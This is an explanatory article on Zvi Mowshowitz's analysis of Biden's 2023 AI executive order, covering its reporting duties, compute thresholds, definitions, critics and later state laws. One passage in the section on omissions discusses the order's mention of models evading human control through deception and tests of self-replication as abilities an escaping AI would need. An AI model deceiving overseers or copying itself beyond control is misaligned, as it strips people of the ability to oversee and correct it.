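# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On the Executive Order" and the dispute over Biden's 2023 AI order

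## The executive order and Mowshowitz's two posts

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It assigned AI work to departments across the federal government, mostly writing reports and guidance, and required a few companies to tell the government about the largest AI models they were training. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, hours after taking office.

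In *On the Executive Order*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the whole text section by section. He spent Halloween reading it and wrote the post the next day. In a companion post, he collected and answered other people's reactions to the order, many of them furious.

Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a blog that covers AI news at great length every week. He was previously a trader, the head of a healthcare startup and a professional Magic: The Gathering player, according to *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a February 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. He believes that AI above a certain level of ability could rapidly produce still more capable AI, and that everyone dies in almost all the ways this could go. He therefore reads the order mainly for what it does about the largest future models, and gives more weight to a duty on a handful of companies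 than to all the pages on hiring, housing and health care.

### What a president can do by order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies under the president. Only Congress can pass statutes and approve spending, so an order can only direct how agencies use the powers and funds they already have. A later president can overturn it at any time, as Tate Ryan-Mosley and Melissa Heikkilä (2023) pointed out in the MIT Technology Review article *Three things to know about the White House’s executive order on AI*.

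The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), shows these limits. Section 13 made the order subject to existing law and available funding, and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. The definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the White House. Biden could only encourage them to act. Parts of the section on visas only required officials to "consider" new rules. Mowshowitz took this to mean that the drafters were unsure how far their powers went, so they told the officials in charge to do whatever the law allowed.

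A president has no general power to command private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the government steer industry for national defense. The Act is best known for letting the government have its own orders filled before those of other customers, but it also lets the government demand information from firms, which is how Biden used it. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most capable models and from owners of very large computing clusters. Presidents have typically reserved the Act for national emergencies. Mowshowitz thought the reporting requirement was reasonable but responded to the use of the Act with "Sigh."

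A different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lay behind the planned rules on foreigners who rent American computing power.

### Training, operations and weights

The models covered by the reporting duties are long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine what comes out when someone puts text in.

Training sets these weights, which start out close to random. The computer runs a piece of text through the model to get a guess at the next word, measures how wrong the guess was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

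An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or addition. The order counted both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which can handle fractions. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the training text, two to make the guess and four to work out the corrections. So training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion fragments takes roughly 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations. Developers can estimate that figure before training, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

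The order set one threshold for this total, which measures the size of a training run, and another for operations per second, which measures the speed of a data center. The two measures are easy to confuse.

Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, and the weights are the product of that spending. Copying them costs next to nothing, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. This is why the order addressed who held the weights of the most capable models and how well they guarded them.

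### The order in outline

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and, by Mowshowitz's count, has a little under 20,000 words. The first three of its thirteen sections state its purpose, set out eight principles, and define 33 terms. Sections 4 to 11 take up the principles one at a time in the same order, and the last two sections deal with administration. The right-hand column below summarizes Mowshowitz's opinion of each section.

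| Section | Subject | Mowshowitz's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose | Standard boilerplate |
| 2 | Eight principles | Lists them without much comment |
| 3 | Definitions | Mostly solid, except the definition of AI |
| 4 | Safety and security | The part that matters most |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | Immigration changes promising, the rest ineffectual |
| 6 | Workers | "Mild and toothless" |
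| 7 | Equity and civil rights | Enforce existing law, write reports, hold a meeting |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers and students | On health care, a laundry list that could lead anywhere |
| 9 | Privacy | Talk, plus some harmless research funding |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | Worth trying, but federal hiring will make it hard |
| 11 | American leadership abroad | Even emptier than the other sections |
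| 12 | Implementation | A council of more or less the 28 top people in the administration |
| 13 | General provisions | A disclaimer, which he jokes about |

Nearly all the order's commands went to officials, and most came with a deadline, commonly 90, 180 or 270 days. Section 4.5, on AI-generated images, sound and text, is typical. Officials had to prepare a report, then guidance within 180 days, then further guidance 180 days later. The council that writes federal purchasing rules might then take the guidance into account. Mowshowitz commented that this is how a federal bureaucracy controls risks.

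Mowshowitz's description of the order as mostly reports is accurate overall, but less reliable about what some of those reports were supposed to lead to. Section 4.3, on power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, also began with risk assessments and guidelines. The officials responsible then had 240 days to coordinate steps by which the government would "mandate such guidelines", in whole or in part, through regulation or other means. If every office had used all its time, that deadline would have fallen about fourteen months after the signing. Mowshowitz sums up the section as reports on cybersecurity, followed by instructions that government carry out their recommendations, and he doesn't mention the prospect of binding rules for private operators.

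### How the posts work

Mowshowitz wanted *On the Executive Order* to be a "clean reference", with the disputes kept for the companion post. He opens with a list of takeaways and his verdict. He then comments on each item in the fact sheet, a summary the White House issued with the order, before going through the order itself.

Mowshowitz deliberately read the fact sheet first, then added updates after reading the full text. This was a good idea, because the two differ. He had wondered whether there was anything behind the fact sheet's promises on privacy, and his update reads "Yep, all talk." The fact sheet implies that labels on AI-generated content are coming, but the order only directs officials to work out how labeling might be done; Mowshowitz presumes that an executive order could not require it outright. The fact sheet also omits the computing thresholds, which he considers the most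 important thing in the order.

The post is a less clean reference than Mowshowitz intended, because he gives opinions throughout and quotes several outside commentators on the thresholds. Still, he reproduces the order's main clauses at length, so readers can usually check his paraphrase against the text. He is not a lawyer, and he chose not to look up the definitions that the order borrowed from other laws. Mowshowitz, who considers himself a journalist, also warns the blog's readers that he works too fast to check every fact fully.

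The companion post begins with measured responses to the fact sheet and the full order, then moves to angry ones from people who saw the order as the start of government control over computing. These people included accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose rules that could slow it. Mowshowitz quotes each person and replies underneath. He included whoever came to his attention through his normal channels, mostly technologists and policy writers on Twitter, so the post is a good guide to the arguments then in circulation but not to what the wider public thought.

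### His verdict

Mowshowitz wrote that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government." Beyond those reports, he found only a few substantive measures: easier immigration for people with AI skills, safeguards on the synthetic biology supply chain, and requirements to report large training runs, large data centers and foreign customers for computing power. He valued the reports mainly as a sign of what might follow. They indicated which agency would probably handle each problem, and they pointed toward possible rules on the training and release of very large models, foreign access to computing, watermarks for AI output and, more vaguely, jobs.

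Mowshowitz therefore thought that whether to welcome the order depended on what a person wanted from later governments. People who wanted AI regulated within the next few years, or who feared that the most advanced models could cause human extinction, should have been happier with the order than without it. Those who wanted no regulation, or none for many years, should have been sadder, provided they did not fear extinction. He saw very little in the order of the immediate, substantial action that some people hoped for and others feared.

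Mowshowitz agrees with the order's opponents that it was a prelude to possible government action, but disagrees with them about whether such action would be good.

Mowshowitz was pleased with the order. Three months later he told 80,000 Hours that the clause on reporting large training runs and data centers mattered far more than everything else in it. He thought the rest was pretty clearly good, though some of the report-writing might waste people's time. He would have preferred stronger measures, but he accepted that Biden had done roughly what a president can do alone and that anything more substantial was up to Congress.

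He also thought people of every view should be glad that the drafting was mostly competent. His one serious complaint was about the definition of AI, which covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". He objected that this might exclude a system that set its own objectives and include an automated toilet flusher. He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a better definition and thought the result was an improvement.

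The complaint is fair, although the drafters had taken the wording from an existing statute. The definition's excessive breadth probably mattered little for companies building large models, since their reporting duty depended on a second, much narrower definition with tests of size and danger. The possible gap is a bigger problem because the narrower definition covers only "an AI model", so anything the definition of AI leaves out is also exempt from the reporting duty.

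Mowshowitz's view of the order does not come from a general fondness for regulation. He founded a think tank, Balsa Research, whose causes include repeal of the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built and American-crewed vessels. In the post he accepts that it is reasonable to worry that light rules will grow heavier over time, and says this has often happened in other fields. He would love to see the order's critics fight regulation in those fields with the same energy, and promises that he will almost always support them.

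## What the order required, what it left out, and how safety advocates judged it

*Decoding the White House AI Executive Order's Achievements* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted about 150 requirements in the order, spread across more than 50 federal bodies. Most called for a report, a plan or guidance from an official. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, for example, had 180 days to report to Biden on AI's effects on the labor market. Some clauses directed agencies to propose rules, such as one that would require American cloud companies to report certain foreign customers. Section 4.2(a) imposed duties directly on companies. A large part of the order changed how the government hired people, granted visas and used AI.

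The order made fairly concrete changes to the government's own practice. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer. The federal personnel office had 60 days to review whether agencies should be able to hire AI specialists without the usual selection procedures, and to allow it where appropriate. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had to speed up visas for people coming to study or work on AI. The order discouraged blanket bans on chatbots and similar tools in government offices. It called for minimum safeguards where an agency's AI affected people's rights or safety, such as telling them about it and letting a human reconsider a decision that went against them.

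Biden also used federal research money to influence private firms. The order only encouraged companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, to help keep buyers from making a dangerous virus. But it required agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy from sellers that screen. Mowshowitz hoped that even pure accelerationists would support this, because the supply of synthetic DNA would need better protection even if nobody built another AI system.

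The deadlines give some idea of Biden's priorities. Stanford HAI found that about 91% of the requirements in section 4, on safety and security, had deadlines, compared with only about half of those on workers and on privacy. Its scholars thought this might show how much worries about national security, particularly bioweapons, had driven the recent debate on AI policy.

### What companies had to report

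Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and explain what it had done to make the model safer.

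The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they developed AI. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, whether a model or cluster had to be reported depended on the amount of computing involved.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy or spread itself.

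As published in the Federal Register, the interim rule required companies to report test results, but not to run tests or to report before releasing a model. The clause on NIST's guidelines does seem to assume that companies would test. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* (2023), instead told readers that companies must perform safety tests and share the results before a release. Mowshowitz worried that a duty to report results might discourage companies from looking for problems. In the companion post, *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), he also gave the counterargument that a company with no tests to report would look conspicuously bad.

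The order also set no standard that a model had to meet. In *AI Executive Order* (2023), Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Jordan Schneider that, as far as he could tell, a company whose red team found that a model would let its developer carry out new kinds of large-scale biological attack could report this and then release the model anyway, even with its weights. Schneider asked about companies with worthless tests or poor security, and saw no enforcement mechanism. Newton thought that companies that shirked their duties could face legal trouble. The two views are compatible, because a company that truthfully reported bad security would have done what section 4.2(a) required.

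Fist still thought the reports were worth having. He believed that the government needed to measure what was going on before it could do anything else, and that an executive order could not go further.

### How far the order went beyond reports

Mowshowitz's description of the order as mostly reports fits least well in section 4, the part he considered most important.

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) ordered the Commerce Department to propose regulations on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Under the first set, an American provider would have to tell the department when a foreigner rented its machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provider would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information about its own customers. The second set would make resellers check the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their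 names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules, as Mowshowitz notes. His summary reads as if the duty already existed, but Commerce still had to propose and finalize the rules.

Stanford HAI saw a difficulty in these provisions, because a cloud company can easily measure how much computing a customer uses but can tell little from that about whether the resulting model could help hackers. To find out, the company might have to inspect the customer's training data, which is often confidential. So the more closely Commerce fitted the rule to real danger, the more surveillance it would involve. Vivek Chilukuri, also of the Center for a New American Security, told Schneider that the government was gaining information and experience that could help it later set explicit limits on foreign use of American cloud computing.

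Two other clauses pointed toward binding rules. One called for steps to make security guidelines mandatory for power grids, banks and other infrastructure. Under the other, section 4.4(a)(i)(B), the Secretary of Homeland Security was to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of dangerous models. Mowshowitz summarizes the subsection as a call for reports on threats and leaves out the part about regulation. That part mattered to anyone who published model weights, because officials had to consider rules on publication itself.

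If anything, these clauses support his view of the order as a prelude more strongly than his own summary does.

### Two definitions

Mowshowitz also asked whether the order's definition of AI covered DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The drafters clearly meant to include image generators, although the definition refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, and a picture is not obviously any of these. The order defines "generative AI" as a class of AI models whose output can include images, and section 10 lists image generators among the AI products that the government should consider first for its own use.

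The toilet flusher is a weak example of how broad the order's definition of AI was. Under the definition's second sentence, AI systems use automated analysis to turn what they perceive into models, then use those models to work out options, and a motion sensor wired to a valve does neither. The definition was still broad, because a thermostat that learns a household's habits arguably does both.

GPT-4's alternative, which Mowshowitz preferred, had a similar problem. A system needed to meet only one of five criteria, and the flusher meets the one about perceiving and acting on its surroundings to achieve an objective. It is excluded only because GPT-4 added an exception for systems that rely solely on preprogrammed rules. GPT-4 did close the gap for systems that set their own objectives, by allowing learned objectives.

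The drafters copied their definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. This was understandable, since a new definition would have left agencies working with two. A vague definition mattered less for companies' reporting duties than for immigration. Stanford HAI asked whether an "AI expert" included a cybersecurity worker or a project manager. A broad reading could greatly expand the visa programs, while a narrow one would mean the changes had very little effect. The statutory definition could not settle this because it covers AI systems, not the people who work on them.

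Mowshowitz mostly liked the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, usually without human labels, be useful in many contexts, and have at least "tens of billions" of parameters (weights). It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching those abilities.

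Mowshowitz particularly liked the order's wording about easy modification and about lowering the barrier for non-experts. That wording covers models that refuse to help with a weapon but can easily be modified to comply.

He had doubts about the minimum size. He read "tens of billions" as 20 billion and thought that minimum was safe for the moment, but he expected that a 13-billion-parameter model might become dangerous enough to qualify. He would have written that such models typically have tens of billions of parameters. He also wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models companies would now build. Schneider had reason to share the doubt because Bill Drexel, a third fellow from the same think tank, told him that a tool for designing biological molecules could in theory be fairly small and still do serious harm.

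The parameter floor may have mattered less in practice, because the interim reporting test was based on the computing used in training and did not mention parameters. That makes it unclear whether a company could have avoided reporting just by making its model smaller. Mowshowitz's wording would have removed that uncertainty.

### What the order left out

Mowshowitz regretted that the order's statement of purpose mentioned threats to national security but not existential risk. He pointed out that the testing work in section 4.1 was entirely about people misusing AI, though he thought existential risk was "of course implied".

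Two clauses elsewhere come closer to it. The definition of a dual-use foundation model lists, among the serious risks, "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The interim reports had to include any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. An AI system that escaped its developers would need abilities like these, so somebody in the White House had evidently thought about the possibility. Mowshowitz reproduces the clause on human control but does not discuss it, and his quotation from the reporting duties stops before the list of tests. The self-replication clause was modest, since it covered only tests that a company had already run, and only until NIST issued its guidelines.

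The order also left out licensing and liability. Mowshowitz called both absences conspicuous, while Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani welcomed them in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* (2023). Licensing would let only approved companies build or release the most advanced models. The three computer scientists argued that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so the government would need increasingly draconian worldwide surveillance to enforce the rule. Liability would make developers legally responsible for what other people do with their models. Nobody can police copies that anyone may download, so they thought that serious enough liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights.

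The order probably left out licensing partly because of the limits on presidential power. Bommasani and others, writing for Stanford HAI, listed licensing among the measures that would be hard to adopt without Congress. The subject was still sensitive in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on AI testing with a clause that ruled out reading it as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

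Companies did not have to disclose their training data either. Damek Davis, one of the people whose reactions Mowshowitz collected, noticed this. Narayanan and colleagues saw a "glaring absence of transparency requirements" on data, on the workers who label it, and on how people use the finished models. They contrasted this with a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries had released the same day. Mowshowitz answered that the order required a good deal of transparency from the largest developers, though not about data or labor, which he thought would be nice to have. He was counting reports to the government, which section 4.2(a) did not require anyone to publish, while his critics had public disclosure in mind.

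Finally, Mowshowitz noticed that China was missing from the fact sheet's list of countries the White House had worked with, and he suspected that nobody had called to ask. The order itself has no such list, and section 2(h) promises to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". But his complaint does hold for section 11, which gave officials their instructions, because it refers repeatedly to allies and partners and never to competitors.

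### The view from the side of openness

Narayanan and colleagues wanted to know whether people could keep publishing model weights and doing open research. They sorted AI policies that might affect this into six categories. The order included all of them except licensing and liability, the category they feared most. They concluded that the order was, on balance, good news for openness.

They accepted the reporting duty with reservations. They doubted that any fixed criterion could predict which individual models would be dangerous. A person could also take a published model and cheaply retrain it to behave very differently without reporting anything. But they thought the reports together could give the government a better picture of the risks. They also saw that a register of models might lead to licensing.

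They disagreed most deeply with Mowshowitz about whether anyone can keep powerful AI away from people who would misuse it. They thought no one could, so they wanted the government to protect the likely targets, and they praised the order for doing this. Its DNA screening would make a virus harder to build whatever AI the attacker had, and its programs for finding software flaws would help defenders fix them before attackers could exploit them. Mowshowitz also supported these defenses but did not think they would be enough. He wrote that he had "zero idea" how things could end well if bad actors got unrestricted access to the most capable models.

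This disagreement explains why the same text could please both sides. Mowshowitz liked the reporting requirement partly because it might lead to limits on the largest models, while Narayanan and colleagues found it acceptable because no such limits existed yet.

They were more worried that agencies would fail to carry the order out. A 2020 order had asked agencies only to list their uses of AI, and 47% of them had failed to file the list, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, which followed the 2023 order line by line, reported that compliance had since improved but that sustained leadership from senior officials was still needed.

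### How people worried about AI risk judged it

Mowshowitz summed up the reaction among people worried about AI as "cautious optimism". Helen Toner, a policy researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, listed many good things in the fact sheet. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett at first thought that the White House had largely missed the issues that mattered, but changed his mind after seeing the full order, which included computing thresholds that the fact sheet had left out.

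The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, took a similar view. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #25* (2023), it acknowledged that the White House was still gathering information and working out good practice, but it expected meaningful progress and saw in the order "a clear commitment to address growing AI risks".

Mowshowitz reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the fact sheet a good start that did not go far enough. Marcus told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that the order might fall short, and that companies would look for loopholes "and surely find them". Some readers who feared extinction from AI thought the reporting threshold was far too high.

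Low expectations probably helped the order's reception. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that some people had considered this much government action a 98th-percentile outcome. They had watched governments do nothing about AI for years and concluded that governments could not act.

But a weak measure can be worse than none. Mowshowitz himself raised the possibility that the public might mistake the order for real action, and that it might crowd out something stronger. A reader of his first post argued that companies could now tell everyone not to worry because they were "already regulated". The same reader suggested that the cost of reporting would shift research from small experiments toward huge models. This seems wrong, since the reporting duty applied to huge models but not to small experiments.

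Platformer gives the crowding-out worry some support. Newton concluded that the AI industry was "being regulated largely on its own terms", with more paperwork and no real hurdles. Biden, by contrast, called the order the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety. In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), Paul Barrett of New York University liked much of the order but warned that it should not distract from the need for laws on privacy, transparency and competition. Unlike people who feared extinction, he wanted officials to deal first with present harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and he thought doing so would also be the best preparation for any larger danger.

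There were reasons to expect the opposite effect. Chilukuri told Schneider that congressional staff often read agency reports, and that the order was broad enough to interest almost every committee. Another LessWrong commenter, writing under the companion post, thought the order's main achievement was to bring terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into government documents. The commenter argued that a fire safety rule for restaurants is easier to pass when the law already has a concept of a restaurant. The comparison is good, but an executive order is less durable than the law on restaurants.

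## The computing thresholds for reporting

Section 4.2(b) of the order set the interim thresholds for reporting, which covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center, with networking of over 100 Gbit/s between its machines and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

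The order, as published in the Federal Register, required the Secretary of Commerce to define the lasting criteria in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly, so the department could raise or lower the thresholds without a new order.

A cluster had to meet all of the conditions to fall under the reporting requirement. The condition on calculation speed mattered far more than the one on networking, which excluded little because many single machines already had faster links than it required, as one person quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out.

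The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialized tool for designing molecules can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Nabeel Qureshi, also quoted in the post, noted that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 would have exceeded the biological threshold if its training data had included DNA, depending on how officials interpreted "primarily".

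Under the order's interim test for foreign cloud customers, a model counted as potentially useful for cyberattacks if it both took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster of the reportable size. A foreign customer could have avoided meeting this test by renting a slower cluster for longer, however large the model.

At least one critic misread the threshold. In a long critique that Mowshowitz quotes in his companion post, the critic equated 10^26 operations with 0.1 exaflops. An exaflop is 10^18 operations, so the threshold was 100 million exaflops, a billion times the critic's figure. Mowshowitz replied to the remark without correcting the error.

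### How much computing this is

A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, performs 10^26 operations in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, which the same cluster could do in about 52 minutes. The cluster would reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes.

Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, assumes 30% of peak speed for some of its training. At that rate the cluster would need about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster a fifth of the size would fall below the reporting threshold, but a company could still use it to train a reportable model in a little over six months.

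Estimates of how many chips the cluster threshold represented varied widely. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, told Mowshowitz it was roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 25,000 with "sparse operations". Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, gave figures of 50,000 and 1.5 million.

Their figures differ because a chip works faster on less precise numbers. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks computing and AI. It performs about half as many with 16-bit numbers and far fewer with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed by skipping calculations when half of the weights are zero.

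| Type of arithmetic | Trillions of operations per second, per H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit, or 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 | 50,000 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 101,000 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 1.5 million |

Heim's figure of 50,000 chips assumes 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. Doshi's 50,000 was for 16-bit arithmetic, so it must include sparsity. The order didn't settle which assumptions to use. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest speed on the data sheet, and so 25,000 chips, but "for training AI" points toward a larger number, since developers rarely train with sparsity.

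Doshi also wrote that a model would need 414 million hours of H100 time to reach the threshold. That figure follows from the chip's 32-bit speed, which is a poor guide because developers do most large-scale training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. At peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours in 16-bit and 14 million in 8-bit.

As a rule, training a model takes six operations per weight for each fragment of training text. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion fragments, therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold for models is 119 times that. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the training software PyTorch, put the same model at about 5 × 10^24, which is six times too high. Chintala also said that regulation began roughly two orders of magnitude above such a model. This is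 right, but it doesn't match his own figure, which would put the threshold only 20 times above the model.

By the same rule, a 19-billion-parameter model would need nearly 900 trillion fragments of text to reach 10^26 operations, over 400 times as many as in Chintala's example. Companies training models that small would normally have been exempt anyway, which largely undercuts Mowshowitz's suspicion that they would build 19-billion-parameter models to stay under the order's minimum size. The minimum could have mattered for biological models, because one with 19 billion parameters would pass 10^23 operations with less than a trillion fragments.

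### The dispute over the level

Mowshowitz had argued for a threshold of about 10^26 before the order came out. He thought a lower one would have seemed unreasonable and met more resistance, while a higher one would have had too little effect. He accepted a real risk that 10^26 was too high. He doubted that any existing model had reached the threshold, except possibly GPT-4, but thought the next generation plausibly would. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold.

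One LessWrong commenter thought the threshold was far too high for a reporting requirement. This objection seems strong, especially given Mowshowitz's belief that any model above the threshold that improved on its predecessors would pose substantial existential risk. If he was right, the government would start receiving reports only once the danger was already substantial. A high threshold makes sense for a ban, because banning a harmless model by mistake is expensive, but requiring an unnecessary report only creates some paperwork.

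The order's text partly addressed this by covering planned training as well as finished models. Officials would probably have heard about the first very large model before it existed, but they would have had no reports on somewhat smaller models to compare it with.

Mowshowitz's political argument is harder to judge. Clark (2024) pointed out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Models above that figure are presumed to pose systemic risk, and their developers must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. European legislators accepted a threshold ten times lower than the order's, with heavier duties attached. But a US president acting alone, under a law meant for national defense, had less room than a legislature, and the order's critics were furious even at 10^26.

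On the other side of the dispute, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," and objected that small companies without big compliance departments would eventually cross the reporting thresholds.

In 2023, small firms were a long way from being able to afford a training run of 10^26 operations. With chips running at 30% of peak speed and renting for an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost roughly $90 million in 8-bit arithmetic and $190 million in 16-bit. The price would have had to fall about a hundredfold before a small firm could afford it. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the computing used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, and spending on hardware accounts for a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 a year for cheaper computing and longer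 runs together. On that trend, a hundredfold fall in price would take more than a decade.

Mowshowitz replied that the developer of an obviously safe system could write a few lines giving the amount of computing, the data center and the standard tests, "and be done with it". He also thought the threshold might need to come down. As training methods improve, 10^26 operations produce a more capable model, so models that fall below a fixed threshold can be increasingly dangerous.

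*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds but agrees that better methods would soon make any fixed number outdated. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the threshold over time so that it affects only a few of the most advanced systems.

Both proposals make sense, but for different purposes. Officials would have to raise the thresholds as everyone's computing grows if they wanted to keep watch on just the few leading developers. Catching every model above a given level of danger would mean lowering the thresholds and dealing with far more companies. The order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds but didn't specify which purpose they should serve.

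### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024).

The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the networking speed for clusters to 300 Gbit/s and excluded sparsity from the calculation, which ruled out the 25,000-chip reading. It still didn't specify 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so the result could differ by a factor of two. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so it could have covered clusters spread over several sites.

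A company would have had to email the bureau every quarter if it was doing anything above the thresholds or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days, and any follow-up questions would have had a seven-day deadline. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

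The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the survey to take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. That would be about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or two months of one person's work, and 1,000 hours each for five. Even at an assumed $200 an hour, the total cost would be $1 million a year, around 1% of the lower estimate above for a single training run.

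So Mowshowitz was right that reporting would be cheap for the companies, though it would have taken more than a few lines. But the estimate is the bureau's own, made before anyone had filed under the rule, and the questions were open-ended. The proposal would have let the bureau ask for "other information" on safety, reliability or risks to national security. It attributed this to the order, but section 4.2(a)(i) of the order lists only training activities, model weights and test results.

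The bureau doesn't appear to have issued a final rule either before or after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the bureau's power to survey industry came from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order. A later administration could probably send out a similar survey without much new legal work.

### The models and laws that came later

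In a 2024 study that the bureau cited, Epoch AI expected the largest models to pass 10^26 operations that year. By its estimates, the first model to do so was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after the order was revoked. xAI must have planned the training run, and probably did most of it, while the order was in force.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25. It estimated that only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. It called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

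In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. These are extrapolations, and developers publish too little for outsiders to count the models reliably. When Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Mandatory reports would have given the government much better numbers.

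The cluster threshold became outdated faster. By November 2026, the largest known AI data center had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 30 times the threshold, and at its theoretical peak the data center could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten hours.

Two states adopted the order's computing threshold in their own laws after the order ended. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. California also addressed Ng's worry about small companies by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

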